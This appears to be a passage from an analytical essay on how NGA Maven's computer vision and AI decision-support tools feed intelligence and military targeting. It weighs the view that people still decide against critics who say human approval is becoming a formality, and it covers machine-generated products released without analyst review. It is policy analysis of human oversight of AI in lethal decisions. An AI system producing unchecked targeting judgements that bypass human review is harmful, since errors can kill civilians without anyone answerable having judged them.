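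When analysts do open an alert, they compare the object's size and shape with known equipment, look at shadows, tracks and nearby vehicles, and check earlier images. Thirty seconds is enough to reject an obvious crane but not to assess a vehicle under netting. Analysts may confirm the object, reject it, or call it only probable. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that he expected any model used for calls at these levels of certainty to have passed the agency's accreditation. The launcher example optimistically assumes that the analyst gets every alert right.

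The NGA reports large gains in speed and volume. Markham testified that combatant commands told the agency Maven had cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision. That figure probably includes images in which the model found nothing and no person looked closely, so it doesn't mean that people examined 40 percent more.

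### Comparison with other sources

One image is rarely enough for a positive identification. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always wants several overlapping sources that point to the same object, such as an intercepted signal from the place where the model found a launcher.

Checking alerts for a matching radio signal can help a lot. Suppose a certain signal comes from 80 percent of real launchers and from 5 percent of the places where the model raises a false alarm. At the lower threshold, 72 of the 90 correct alerts and about 50 of the 999 false ones would have a matching signal. An alert with a signal would therefore be right 59 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for all alerts. But if the analyst dropped every alert without a signal, 18 launchers that the model had found would be lost, in addition to those the model missed.

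The calculation also assumes that the two sources go wrong for different reasons. An adversary who puts a transmitter on a wooden decoy can fool both sources. Two vision models trained on the same labels are a poor substitute for two sources because they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Software often also matches reports to detections that have similar coordinates, times or names. The analyst judges whether a matched report supports the identification, but may never see a relevant report that has the wrong coordinates.

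### Language models, drafting and review

After the check, the analyst records an observation and may write a report. Some reports already take much less staff time because of computer vision. When a reporter asked about Gaza in 2024, Whitworth described a product that had taken about 600 staff hours when the agency began making it and now took about 200, which is still five working weeks for one person. He credited computer vision and better databases, without separating their effects.

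Language models can take over parts of this remaining work. They can find earlier reports that use different words for the same equipment, summarise them, combine reports about one site into a single account, and write a first draft. The NGA has announced that it is preparing to introduce generative AI and that human oversight remains essential. Its analysts, managers, support staff and technical teams will all be able to use it, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers government contracting. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the agency was running at least three tests of multimodal models, which can link what computer vision finds in an image to text. Analysts could then use ordinary language to ask questions about detections.

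The agency already automates some simpler text work. Whitworth described a system for maritime safety warnings that cut processing time by about 65 percent. The office that uses it handles 1,100 automated messages a day, with 35 percent fewer errors in database entries. That figure doesn't cover errors in summaries.

When a language model drafts from retrieved documents, a similar threshold determines which documents it receives. Suppose an agency holds 400 reports on a base, and the search software passes the 20 closest matches to the model. The only report that identifies the launchers as inflatable decoys ranks 27th. The model's draft could then match all 20 reports and still be wrong about the base. An analyst who checked each sentence against its source would find no mistake. To catch the error, the analyst would have to run another search or already know about the decoys.

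The CIA plans to use AI for more than search and summary. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). According to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*, the assistants will draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check work against tradecraft standards. Key judgements are the main conclusions at the top of an intelligence report, and may be all that a busy reader reads. If the model drafts them, the analyst starts with a conclusion and has to decide whether the evidence supports it, instead of reaching one from the evidence.

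US tradecraft standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. A model can fairly easily check whether a draft states a level of confidence, but checking whether that level is right is much harder, especially if the same model wrote the draft from the same 20 reports.

Another person normally reviews the report before someone with release authority sends it out. Reviewers can ask whether the images support the wording and send the draft back. But they see the launchers the analyst confirmed, not the roughly 99,000 tiles without an alert or the 380 reports the search left out.

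This matters most when a report concludes that something is absent. At the higher threshold, the model misses 30 percent of launchers, so a valley with one launcher in it would produce no alert 30 percent of the time. An analyst who then wrote "there are no launchers in the valley" would be wrong, even though "we found no launchers in the valley" may be true. Before approving the stronger claim, a reviewer needs to know whether a person checked the images of the valley or only the model did.

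### From a detection to a proposed target

People can use a detection before the report is finished. NGA Maven's detections also appear in the Maven Smart System, so a military user may see a box before any NGA analyst has written about it. Markham testified that by March 2026, NGA Maven was connected to more than 40 tools in the armed services and combatant commands and had over 30,000 active users.

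Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes the screen, drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations. The software combines data from more than 150 sources. It puts yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Its AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapons to assign to each target.

In outline, people decide whether a detected object becomes a target and whether to strike it. A user selects a detection and proposes it as a target. People identify the object and check for civilians and legal restrictions, the recommender software suggests ways to attack it, and the officer with the authority to order an attack makes the final decision. By then, the model has placed and labeled the box around the object, and the recommender has determined which weapons appear as options.

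The display is already biased towards finding a target before the analyst starts. A yellow box marks a potential target, although the model may only have recognised the shape of a vehicle. In the launcher example, about 100 of the 170 boxes at the higher threshold would be around something other than a launcher. The blue outlines depend on records, so a clinic that nobody had recorded would have no outline. A user could take the missing outline to mean that the area was clear, when nobody had checked.

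Tom's Hardware also reports that Whitworth, who had left the NGA by then, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The NGA's own text of his May 2025 speech is the better source, and it gives the figure of 1,000 only as the Army's goal for decisions. The difference matters because people need time to make each decision, while software can easily produce that many recommendations.

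### Machine-generated GEOINT

For some products, the NGA has removed the analyst's check. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency now puts a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" around every AI-generated product. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the fullest account, quotes him as saying that "no human hands" take part in the template or the dissemination. He also called what the reader sees "100 percent machine-generated".

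Whitworth explained that the label has a matrix showing whether a machine did the dissemination or the "exploitation", meaning the analysis of the image. People have quite different roles depending on the combination.

| Analysis of the image | Dissemination | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Person | Sends the product, perhaps without checking the image |
| Person | Machine | Judges the image, but doesn't send this product to this reader |
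| Machine | Machine | None for this product; people trained the model and set the rules beforehand |

"No human hands" fits the last row best. Even there, people chose the classes, labelled the training images, set the threshold and decided who would receive the product, but they didn't look at this image and approve the judgement before it went out. The judgement is therefore autonomous in action, although a person still has to decide whether to act on it.

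Whitworth said that commanders, the secretary of defense and the president needed to know when a product was machine-generated so that they could assess it and perhaps ask more questions. Breaking Defense took this to mean that such products were circulating at the highest levels of government. An NGA spokesperson said that software writes the annotation from the information in the product. The agency would not release the template or its full text, so it is unclear whether readers also learn the model's threshold or how often it misses things. Without that information, a president can learn from the label that no analyst checked the image but cannot judge how much that matters.

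Whitworth said in the same talk that a model used for targeting, warning or safe navigation may need a person to double-check it. This fits the arithmetic of the launcher example. For 99 percent of alerts to be right at 70 percent recall, the model could raise a false alarm on only about one empty tile in 140,000. That precision would be much easier to reach when counting large aircraft at a known airfield. Such counts are probably better candidates for automatic release than the results of a search for hidden launchers, though the NGA hasn't said publicly which products it releases automatically.

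It is also unclear how far they had spread by late 2026. Markham testified in March that automated tools for detecting change, extracting features and recognising patterns do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. That is a share of tasks, not of finished products, and a person may check the result. According to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*, the head of the NGA's commercial operations said in May that 85 to 90 percent of contracts awarded so far under Luno, the agency's programme for buying commercial analysis, use some form of AI. These contractors may still have an analyst approve everything they deliver.

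Neither Markham nor his director told Congress that spring how many products were machine-generated. In her written testimony, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, Bredenkamp (2026) said that analysts use computer vision to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence", which still puts analysts in charge of all three steps. Machine analysis had clearly become routine at the NGA by 2026, but officials do not seem to have said publicly how often a product reaches its reader without anyone checking it.

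Accounts also differ on when this began. Whitworth called the practice "new and different" in June 2025. Ten months earlier, he had told the Defense Writers Group that the agency had used computer vision for decades and that it sometimes produced "automatic findings and text". In April 2026, Semafor reported that the CIA had created the first intelligence report written without human involvement, though later in the same article it wrote only that the report "may be" the first.

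These accounts probably describe different things. The practice of attaching a line of automatic text to an image could be many years old, the NGA's routine label dates from about 2025, and the CIA may have been the first to have a model write a whole report in prose. If a labelled NGA product with machine analysis counts as an intelligence report, the NGA produced one at least ten months before the CIA did.

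Bredenkamp has since described the division of labour more carefully than "no human hands". In May 2026 she said that AI handles volume, speed and pattern recognition, and that people remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Her wording allows for other decisions to be made without a person in the loop. Somebody has to decide in advance which ones, much as somebody has to set the threshold.

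## The view that models assist and people decide

Maven's officials have described it in much the same way since it began. In July 2017 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, told a Washington conference that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general and the project's first director, was still cautious in February 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he wrote on social media that language models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons, and he thought the company's limits were reasonable.

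US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, has said that people make the decisions in live operations. Schuyler Moore, then its chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She added that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end". In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said in a video that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Reuters reported that month that Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

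The Israeli military took the same position in April 2024, after press reports about a system called Lavender. It described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and said its directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently.

These statements make different claims. Cooper's covers only the order to fire, so an officer who approved every strike after a two-second glance would satisfy it. Moore's covers every step, so one unchecked step would refute it. The Israeli statement goes further, because an independent examination has to rely on something other than the machine's output. Evidence for Cooper's claim is fairly easy to produce but does little to support the other two.

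They also differ on how long the arrangement will last. Cukor and Shanahan were describing the technology of their day, while Cooper said "always".

### The argument in five premises

At its strongest, the position has five premises:

1. The model has no authority to act. It can draw a box or rank a list, but nobody is attacked until a person does something.
2. A named person approves the identification, and a named person orders the strike.
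3. People chose what the model looks for, labelled its examples and can correct it.
4. People answer for the result.
5. Without the model, nobody would look at most of the data.

The claim that models lack authority is the easiest of these to defend. A commander can order a strike because he or she has been appointed and has orders, and neither is true of software. According to a Council on Foreign Relations transcript, a questioner asked Whitworth whether the NGA held decisions involving AI to a different standard. He answered that accountability stays with a human, specifically a commander. He added that the United States was not at a point in its history where machines decide to hit unwitting enemies, and that this was "certainly not what I've been instructed to do".

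Commanders have always depended on other people's work to make decisions. A general who attacks because a lieutenant reported a launcher has made a decision, even though the general never saw the launcher and had no time to check. Nobody would say that the lieutenant ordered the attack. Critics reply that a commander who depends on a model's identification has hardly decided anything, but relying on a model should be as compatible with deciding as relying on a lieutenant is.

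The comparison is a good one, except that a general can ask the lieutenant what the vehicle looked like and how sure the lieutenant is, and the lieutenant risks their career by guessing. A model's detection comes with only a score and perhaps a small picture. The analyst is supposed to make up the difference by examining the image for the commander, so the argument that people decide depends entirely on the analyst's check.

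Being accountable for a result is also different from deciding it. A navy holds a captain responsible when the ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep while someone else steered. This rule is sensible because it gives captains a reason to train the crew and choose the watch carefully. Similarly, accountability gives a commander a strong reason to demand good models and careful analysts, but it can't prove that anyone judged a particular target.

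Whitworth said in his interview with The Cipher Brief that "it takes humans to train the machine to ensure that it's right". People shape the model through the classes and labels they choose, but this doesn't establish that they control what it does with a new image.

The last premise is about the alternative to using the model. In the launcher example, the analyst has time to check 480 tiles. If the analyst picked them at random, they would contain half a launcher on average, while 480 of the alerts from the lower threshold would contain about 40 launchers. A real analyst knows where launchers tend to be and would do much better than chance, so the true gain is smaller. Still, the 10 launchers that the threshold hides are a poor reason to give up the model if the analyst would miss nearly all launchers without it.

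This is a strong argument for using models, though it doesn't by itself establish who decides. It does counter the common complaint that models take judgements away from people, since the analyst in the example judges 40 launchers, most of which would otherwise have gone unseen.

### Coaches, mentors and humility

Whitworth was at first sceptical of Maven. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site that summarises Katrina Manson's reporting on the programme, he changed his mind after seeing how easily Maven fitted into combat scenarios. He then began calling commanders himself to promote its latest features. His early doubts make his support more persuasive, but by the time he gave most of his public explanations, he was responsible for the programme's success.

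He explained the analysts' role most fully in June 2025, in the talk where he described the label for machine-generated GEOINT. He said people would be important "as coaches and mentors to these models". He was thinking of staff whose letters of appreciation he signed, some of whom had served for more than 40 years. He said they had wisdom and "a certain intuitive approach", and suggested that no one was better suited to keep refining the models.

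Comparing the analyst to a coach fits the work of labelling images and correcting mistakes. It is less helpful for explaining who decides, because a coach prepares the player but does not take the shot. An analyst who only coached would have a lot of influence over the model in general but none over its analysis of the current image.

Whitworth wanted both people and AI to show humility in interpreting current images. He said people should accept help because the volume of data has become enormous. Breaking Defense reported that he also called for "a little bit of AI humility" in targeting, warning and safety of navigation, where the model may need to "accept that a human needs to double check". Since a model can't be humble, engineers would have to build software that holds such detections until a person has checked them.

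It isn't clear how much that would cover. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth had summed up his agency's entire mission with the same three words, targeting, warning and safety. If a person had to double-check everything in those areas, a machine could release almost nothing alone, yet the agency was already sending out products that "no human hands" had touched. He said only that a check "may" be needed, so presumably somebody decides which products get one.

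Defense One quoted him in May 2025 as "very confident" in his people and their ability to train the models, but for targeting he still wanted corroboration from other sources.

He was much less sure about the future. After describing how models help discover targets at scale and speed, he asked himself whether this would ultimately become autonomous and answered, "Don't know." He then said that autonomy was un-American in offensive operations, though probably not in defensive ones, and deferred to his chain of command. So the best-known defender of the view that people decide was describing current practice, and he left open whether it would last.

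### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

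The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) allows a semi-autonomous weapon, by itself, to find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the missile to its target. The operator must keep control over the decision to select individual targets or specific groups of targets. A particular formation of tanks would count as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general.

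Suppose a vision model finds three launchers in a valley, software ranks them, and an officer selects all three for attack by guided missiles. This system is semi-autonomous because the officer selected the targets, even though machines did everything else. If the officer instead sends a drone to destroy any launcher of that type in the valley, the drone is autonomous, although a person chose the type, place and time.

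Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous systems, such as the ship's gun, that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive does not ban offensive autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using them, contrary to a number of news reports. Whitworth's line between offence and defence resembles the exemption for defensive systems, but his view that offensive autonomy is un-American expresses a military tradition, or perhaps a hope. A future secretary could approve such a weapon without breaking the directive.

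The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 US government paper called the term flexible and explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement means broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used. It doesn't require manual control, so an officer can satisfy the rule before launch by deciding where to send the weapon.

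Flexibility is useful because a person who had to approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles would be too late. Flexible wording is also hard to violate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new directive reused the 2012 wording instead of clarifying it. Allies use similar language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

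### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a model that counts aircraft for a morning report or a model on an unarmed surveillance drone.

The Maven Smart System is a harder case because it connects detections to weapons. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment, and another could reply that missiles work without it, as they did before 2017.

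Under either answer, the senior officials would not have to review the software. If it isn't part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply. If it is part of one, it cues potential targets to an operator who selects them, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. The classification does affect other requirements. As part of a weapon system, the software would have to pass realistic tests against an adversary who tries to fool it, draw on data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and have an interface that trained operators readily understand. If it isn't part of a weapon system, the directive requires none of this, though other Pentagon policies may require some of it.

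The directive requires tests of AI inside weapons, but it doesn't cover a model outside the weapon that helps choose the target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates this gap when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific testing for it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would make sense, because a wrong identification can kill the same people whether the error occurs in the missile or in software at headquarters. But it would be hard to decide which software counts as part of the weapon. NGA Maven's models feed more than 40 tools, and some of their detections go into warnings that no one uses for a strike.

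The wider dispute is also unsettled. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the definitions to starting over, but begins from the problem that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new version seems to have been public by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without publishing it. By law, it must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change.

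The memorandum is often cited as keeping people accountable. It says commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", but the obligations listed just before concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans, not mistaken targets abroad. AI systems must also be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system that acts first and lets a person correct it afterwards could meet that definition.

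The introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. This fits the view that people decide, since commanders are supposed to make the decisions. It also means that accountability for the models falls mostly on people who want to use them.

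NSPM-11 rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes a framework issued with the memorandum in October 2024. That framework barred agencies from sending out analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that let readers recognise it. The NGA's machine-generated label, which appeared within months, is such a warning. The agency can keep the label, but it may no longer have to unless the replacement policy restored the requirement.

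Congress might put some of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and specify in more detail what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

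The records may be the most useful part. An inspector could use them to find targets that later proved wrong and see whether the people who approved those targets had looked at anything besides the model's output.

Targeting doctrine may also have changed, though the evidence is limited. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), the Russian tabloid Life.ru's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that gives AI a more important role in future targeting. According to its headline, the Pentagon will trust AI to choose the targets, a much stronger claim than the one in the summary itself.

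Written rules also depend on people following them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets or process surveillance. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Monitoring is how an agency would learn that a released model had started to fail. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding, and the office that teaches them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

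### Standards for intelligence analysis

The rules for weapons provide little guidance on the analyst's judgement, which comes under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), last rewritten in 2015. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. In the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote* (2025), Whitworth was describing objectivity when he compared his analysts to baseball umpires who "call balls and strikes".

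ICD 203 also contains nine tradecraft standards. These require analysts to describe sources and uncertainty, consider alternative explanations, argue clearly and explain how a judgement has changed since the last report. Analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45 percent and "likely" 55 to 80 percent.

The scale shows how far a detection is from a finished judgement. In the launcher example, 8 percent of the alerts at the lower threshold were right, so an analyst who knew nothing else would have to write that a launcher was "very unlikely". At the higher threshold, 41 percent were right, which is still "unlikely". When a radio signal matched a lower-threshold alert, the alert was right 59 percent of the time, or "likely". An analyst who follows ICD 203 therefore can't simply pass on the model's box as a finding. Defenders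 of the position could emphasize this more than they do, since it describes something a person adds besides approval.

The standards also have limits. They apply to the report as a whole and don't specify how many of a model's detections an analyst should open. They also predate language models that can write a report. Such a model can use the right words for uncertainty without having estimated it properly.

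The intelligence community's directive on AI, ICD 505, dates from January 2025 and mainly covers who governs AI across the agencies. The community's 2020 AI ethics principles are more relevant. They call for human judgement to temper what the technology suggests, especially when an action could deprive people of their civil liberties, but they don't require a person to approve every product. NSPM-11 orders the agencies to bring their AI policies into line with the memorandum, so these documents may also change.

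### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The United States has promoted similar principles abroad through its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it. The declaration isn't legally binding, but endorsing states agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to test systems throughout their lives.

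The declaration is broader than Directive 3000.09, because the State Department's explanation of military AI includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. It also calls for personnel who use or approve such systems to have enough training to understand their limits and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A government that asks for this training has accepted that a person can approve something without really judging it.

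Negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. States have discussed these weapons there since 2014. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that they agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. It also reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that a system that uses AI only for intelligence analysis is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. Most of the NGA's models would then fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

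One draft provision would have required a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The American and Russian delegations had it removed on the last day of the September session, along with requirements that systems act "predictably" and "reliably". This account comes from Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report based on three people familiar with the closed meetings.

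If the account is right, it is awkward for the position, because the United States maintains that people always make the final decision and so should have little trouble accepting a duty to check. The United States may have had other reasons to object. American policy allows for autonomous weapons, which couldn't meet such a duty for each target, and governments often resist binding wording even when they already do what it requires. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, also obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Still, the deleted sentence would have made the official description of current practice an obligation.

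The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had backed a month earlier. There will probably be no new international rule before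 late 2028.

### What the position does not claim

Of these statements and rules, only Moore's remark about every step implies that a person has checked every intelligence product. Whitworth asked for a double check in particular kinds of work, and his agency labels some products because no analyst has examined the image. A commander who receives one of these products still decides what to do about it, so the practice is consistent with the claim that people decide on strikes, but not with the claim that people make every intelligence judgement.

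The position also does not guarantee that the human decision is well informed. Suppose a model marks a crane as a launcher, an analyst with a long queue confirms it in ten seconds, and a commander orders a strike that hits the crane. All five of the position's premises are true in this case: the model had no authority, a named person approved each step, people had labelled the training images, the commander will answer for the mistake, and nobody would have looked at that image without the model.

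## The view that the human decision is becoming a formality

Critics would say that nobody really decided to hit the crane. The analyst and the commander both approved the strike, but an approval is a formality when the person would have given it whether or not the model was right. If the analyst would have confirmed anything the model marked after the same ten-second look, the commander learned nothing more from the confirmation than from the model's box.

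In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the international lawyers Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute dispute the common view that decision-support software merely adds to human decision-making. They argue from Israel's reported use of it since October 2023 that it now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement". Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, objects that Anthropic's stand against fully autonomous weapons makes a person's authorisation look like the main safeguard. The ICRC wants AI to support human decisions "rather than impair or replace" them, which is a stricter standard than requiring approval, because a person can still approve an impaired decision.

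The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) defines the human agency that people could lose as the capacity to foresee what a system will do in a given context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark led the project, and its 49 contributors included Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director. His participation suggests that critics and defenders disagree less about the goal than about whether current practice meets it.

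The critics have four main complaints: the software determines what people see, it leaves them too little time to decide, they can't see the reasons for its output, and the blame falls on them. These complaints often appear together, but they rest on different assumptions and require different remedies.

### The model sets the options

In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, Dorsey (2025) compares the commander's position to looking at the world through a straw. Software may recommend a few targets or courses of action without showing how many others there were or how it ranked them.

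Suppose an AI model considers 12 ways to attack a launcher and shows a commander the best three by time, distance and fuel. Each of the three would probably kill four civilians in the building next door. The building will be empty in two hours, but waiting isn't one of the 12 options. The commander compares the three carefully and picks one. This is a real decision, but the set of options had already settled the most important question, which was whether to attack while the civilians were there. That question also matters legally, because Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to carry it out.

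The order and wording of the options can also influence the choice. Dorsey warns that people may overrate whoever is at the top of a target list, and that a first estimate of civilian deaths may pull later estimates towards it. Wood and colleagues raise the problem of framing, citing a 1981 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In its best-known experiment, 72 percent of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22 percent of another group preferred the certain programme when told that 400 people would die under it. A targeting screen could similarly show the same risk as "85 percent chance of no civilian deaths" or "15 percent chance of killing civilians".

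A model can also give people an option they would not otherwise have had. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was aimed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

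Without the detection, the commander might never have had to decide about the vehicle. But the model correctly detected a vehicle, and a person seems to have judged it to be a threat. The case therefore supports the claim that models set the options, but it counts against the claim that the human decision was a formality.

Defenders reply that human staffs have always filtered what commanders see, and that commanders rely on them much as a general relies on a lieutenant's report. They have a point, since a commander can make a real decision from a short list. But the critics' argument also requires that the commander can't easily look beyond the list. An officer who knows about the building next door may mention it unprompted, whereas the software in the example considers only time, distance and fuel. Its omissions also spread further than a single staff's, because a careless ranking rule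 misleads everyone who uses the software.

One advantage of software here is that it can keep a complete list of the options it discarded. The reply shows that the commander still decides, but whoever wrote the ranking rule had already made part of the decision, probably without knowing about this launcher or this building.

### Speed and volume

Bo and Dorsey argue in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024) that the speed and number of proposals may make human judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless", even if every proposal goes to a person. They also expect a longer list of targets to lead to more strikes because of action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better.

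Errors can grow much faster than the number of proposals. Suppose ten people each spend eight hours checking proposed targets, and a tenth of the proposals are wrong. The figures are invented, including the share of errors that each kind of check would catch.

| | 80 proposals | 800 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Wrong proposals | 8 | 80 |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 25% |
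| Errors approved | 2 | 60 |

Ten times as many proposals lead to thirty times as many approved errors even when the model is equally accurate, so the increase would not show up in a test of the model alone.

The usual reply is that time pressure is older than AI. Bo and Dorsey accept this and write that rapid decisions are a concern with or without such software. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites air-defence crews who may have only seconds to authorise fire, a problem that long predates today's models.

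But the reply overlooks a distinction that *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* draws between inherent and induced scarcity of time. The scarcity is inherent for a crew with a missile 20 seconds away. It is induced for the ten people in the example, who have six minutes for each proposal because somebody expects them to deal with all 800. They could check 80 properly and leave the rest. In a case that Bo and Dorsey cite, the pressure came from how the organisation measured success. An Israeli official told the magazine +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

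So the reply works for the missile crew but not for the targeting cell. It also narrows the critics' conclusion, because a commander could use the same model to give people more time. If the model cuts an analyst's search from five hours to one, the analyst could spend the other four checking the results. That depends on whether the commander asks for better identifications or more of them.

Commanders may have good reasons to want faster decisions. They often hope to complete Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting before the enemy does. Bo and Dorsey report the criticism that the cycle suits air combat better than fighting in cities, where soldiers who wait can often see more and find more options. The criticism seems right when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but much less so when it is a mobile launcher preparing to fire.

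The legal duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible in the circumstances, so one could argue that an analyst with six minutes has a smaller duty than one with an hour. That may be fair to the analyst, but it would be strange if a headquarters could reduce its own duty by setting a higher quota.

### The person has nothing to check the model against

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little about why the machine had flagged them. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft objects more generally that officers who approve AI-generated targets are "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect".

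The objection is that the targeter in Manson's anecdote would have had trouble telling if the proposals were bad. The anecdote doesn't establish that he accepted wrong targets, and he may have changed his mind because the proposals were good.

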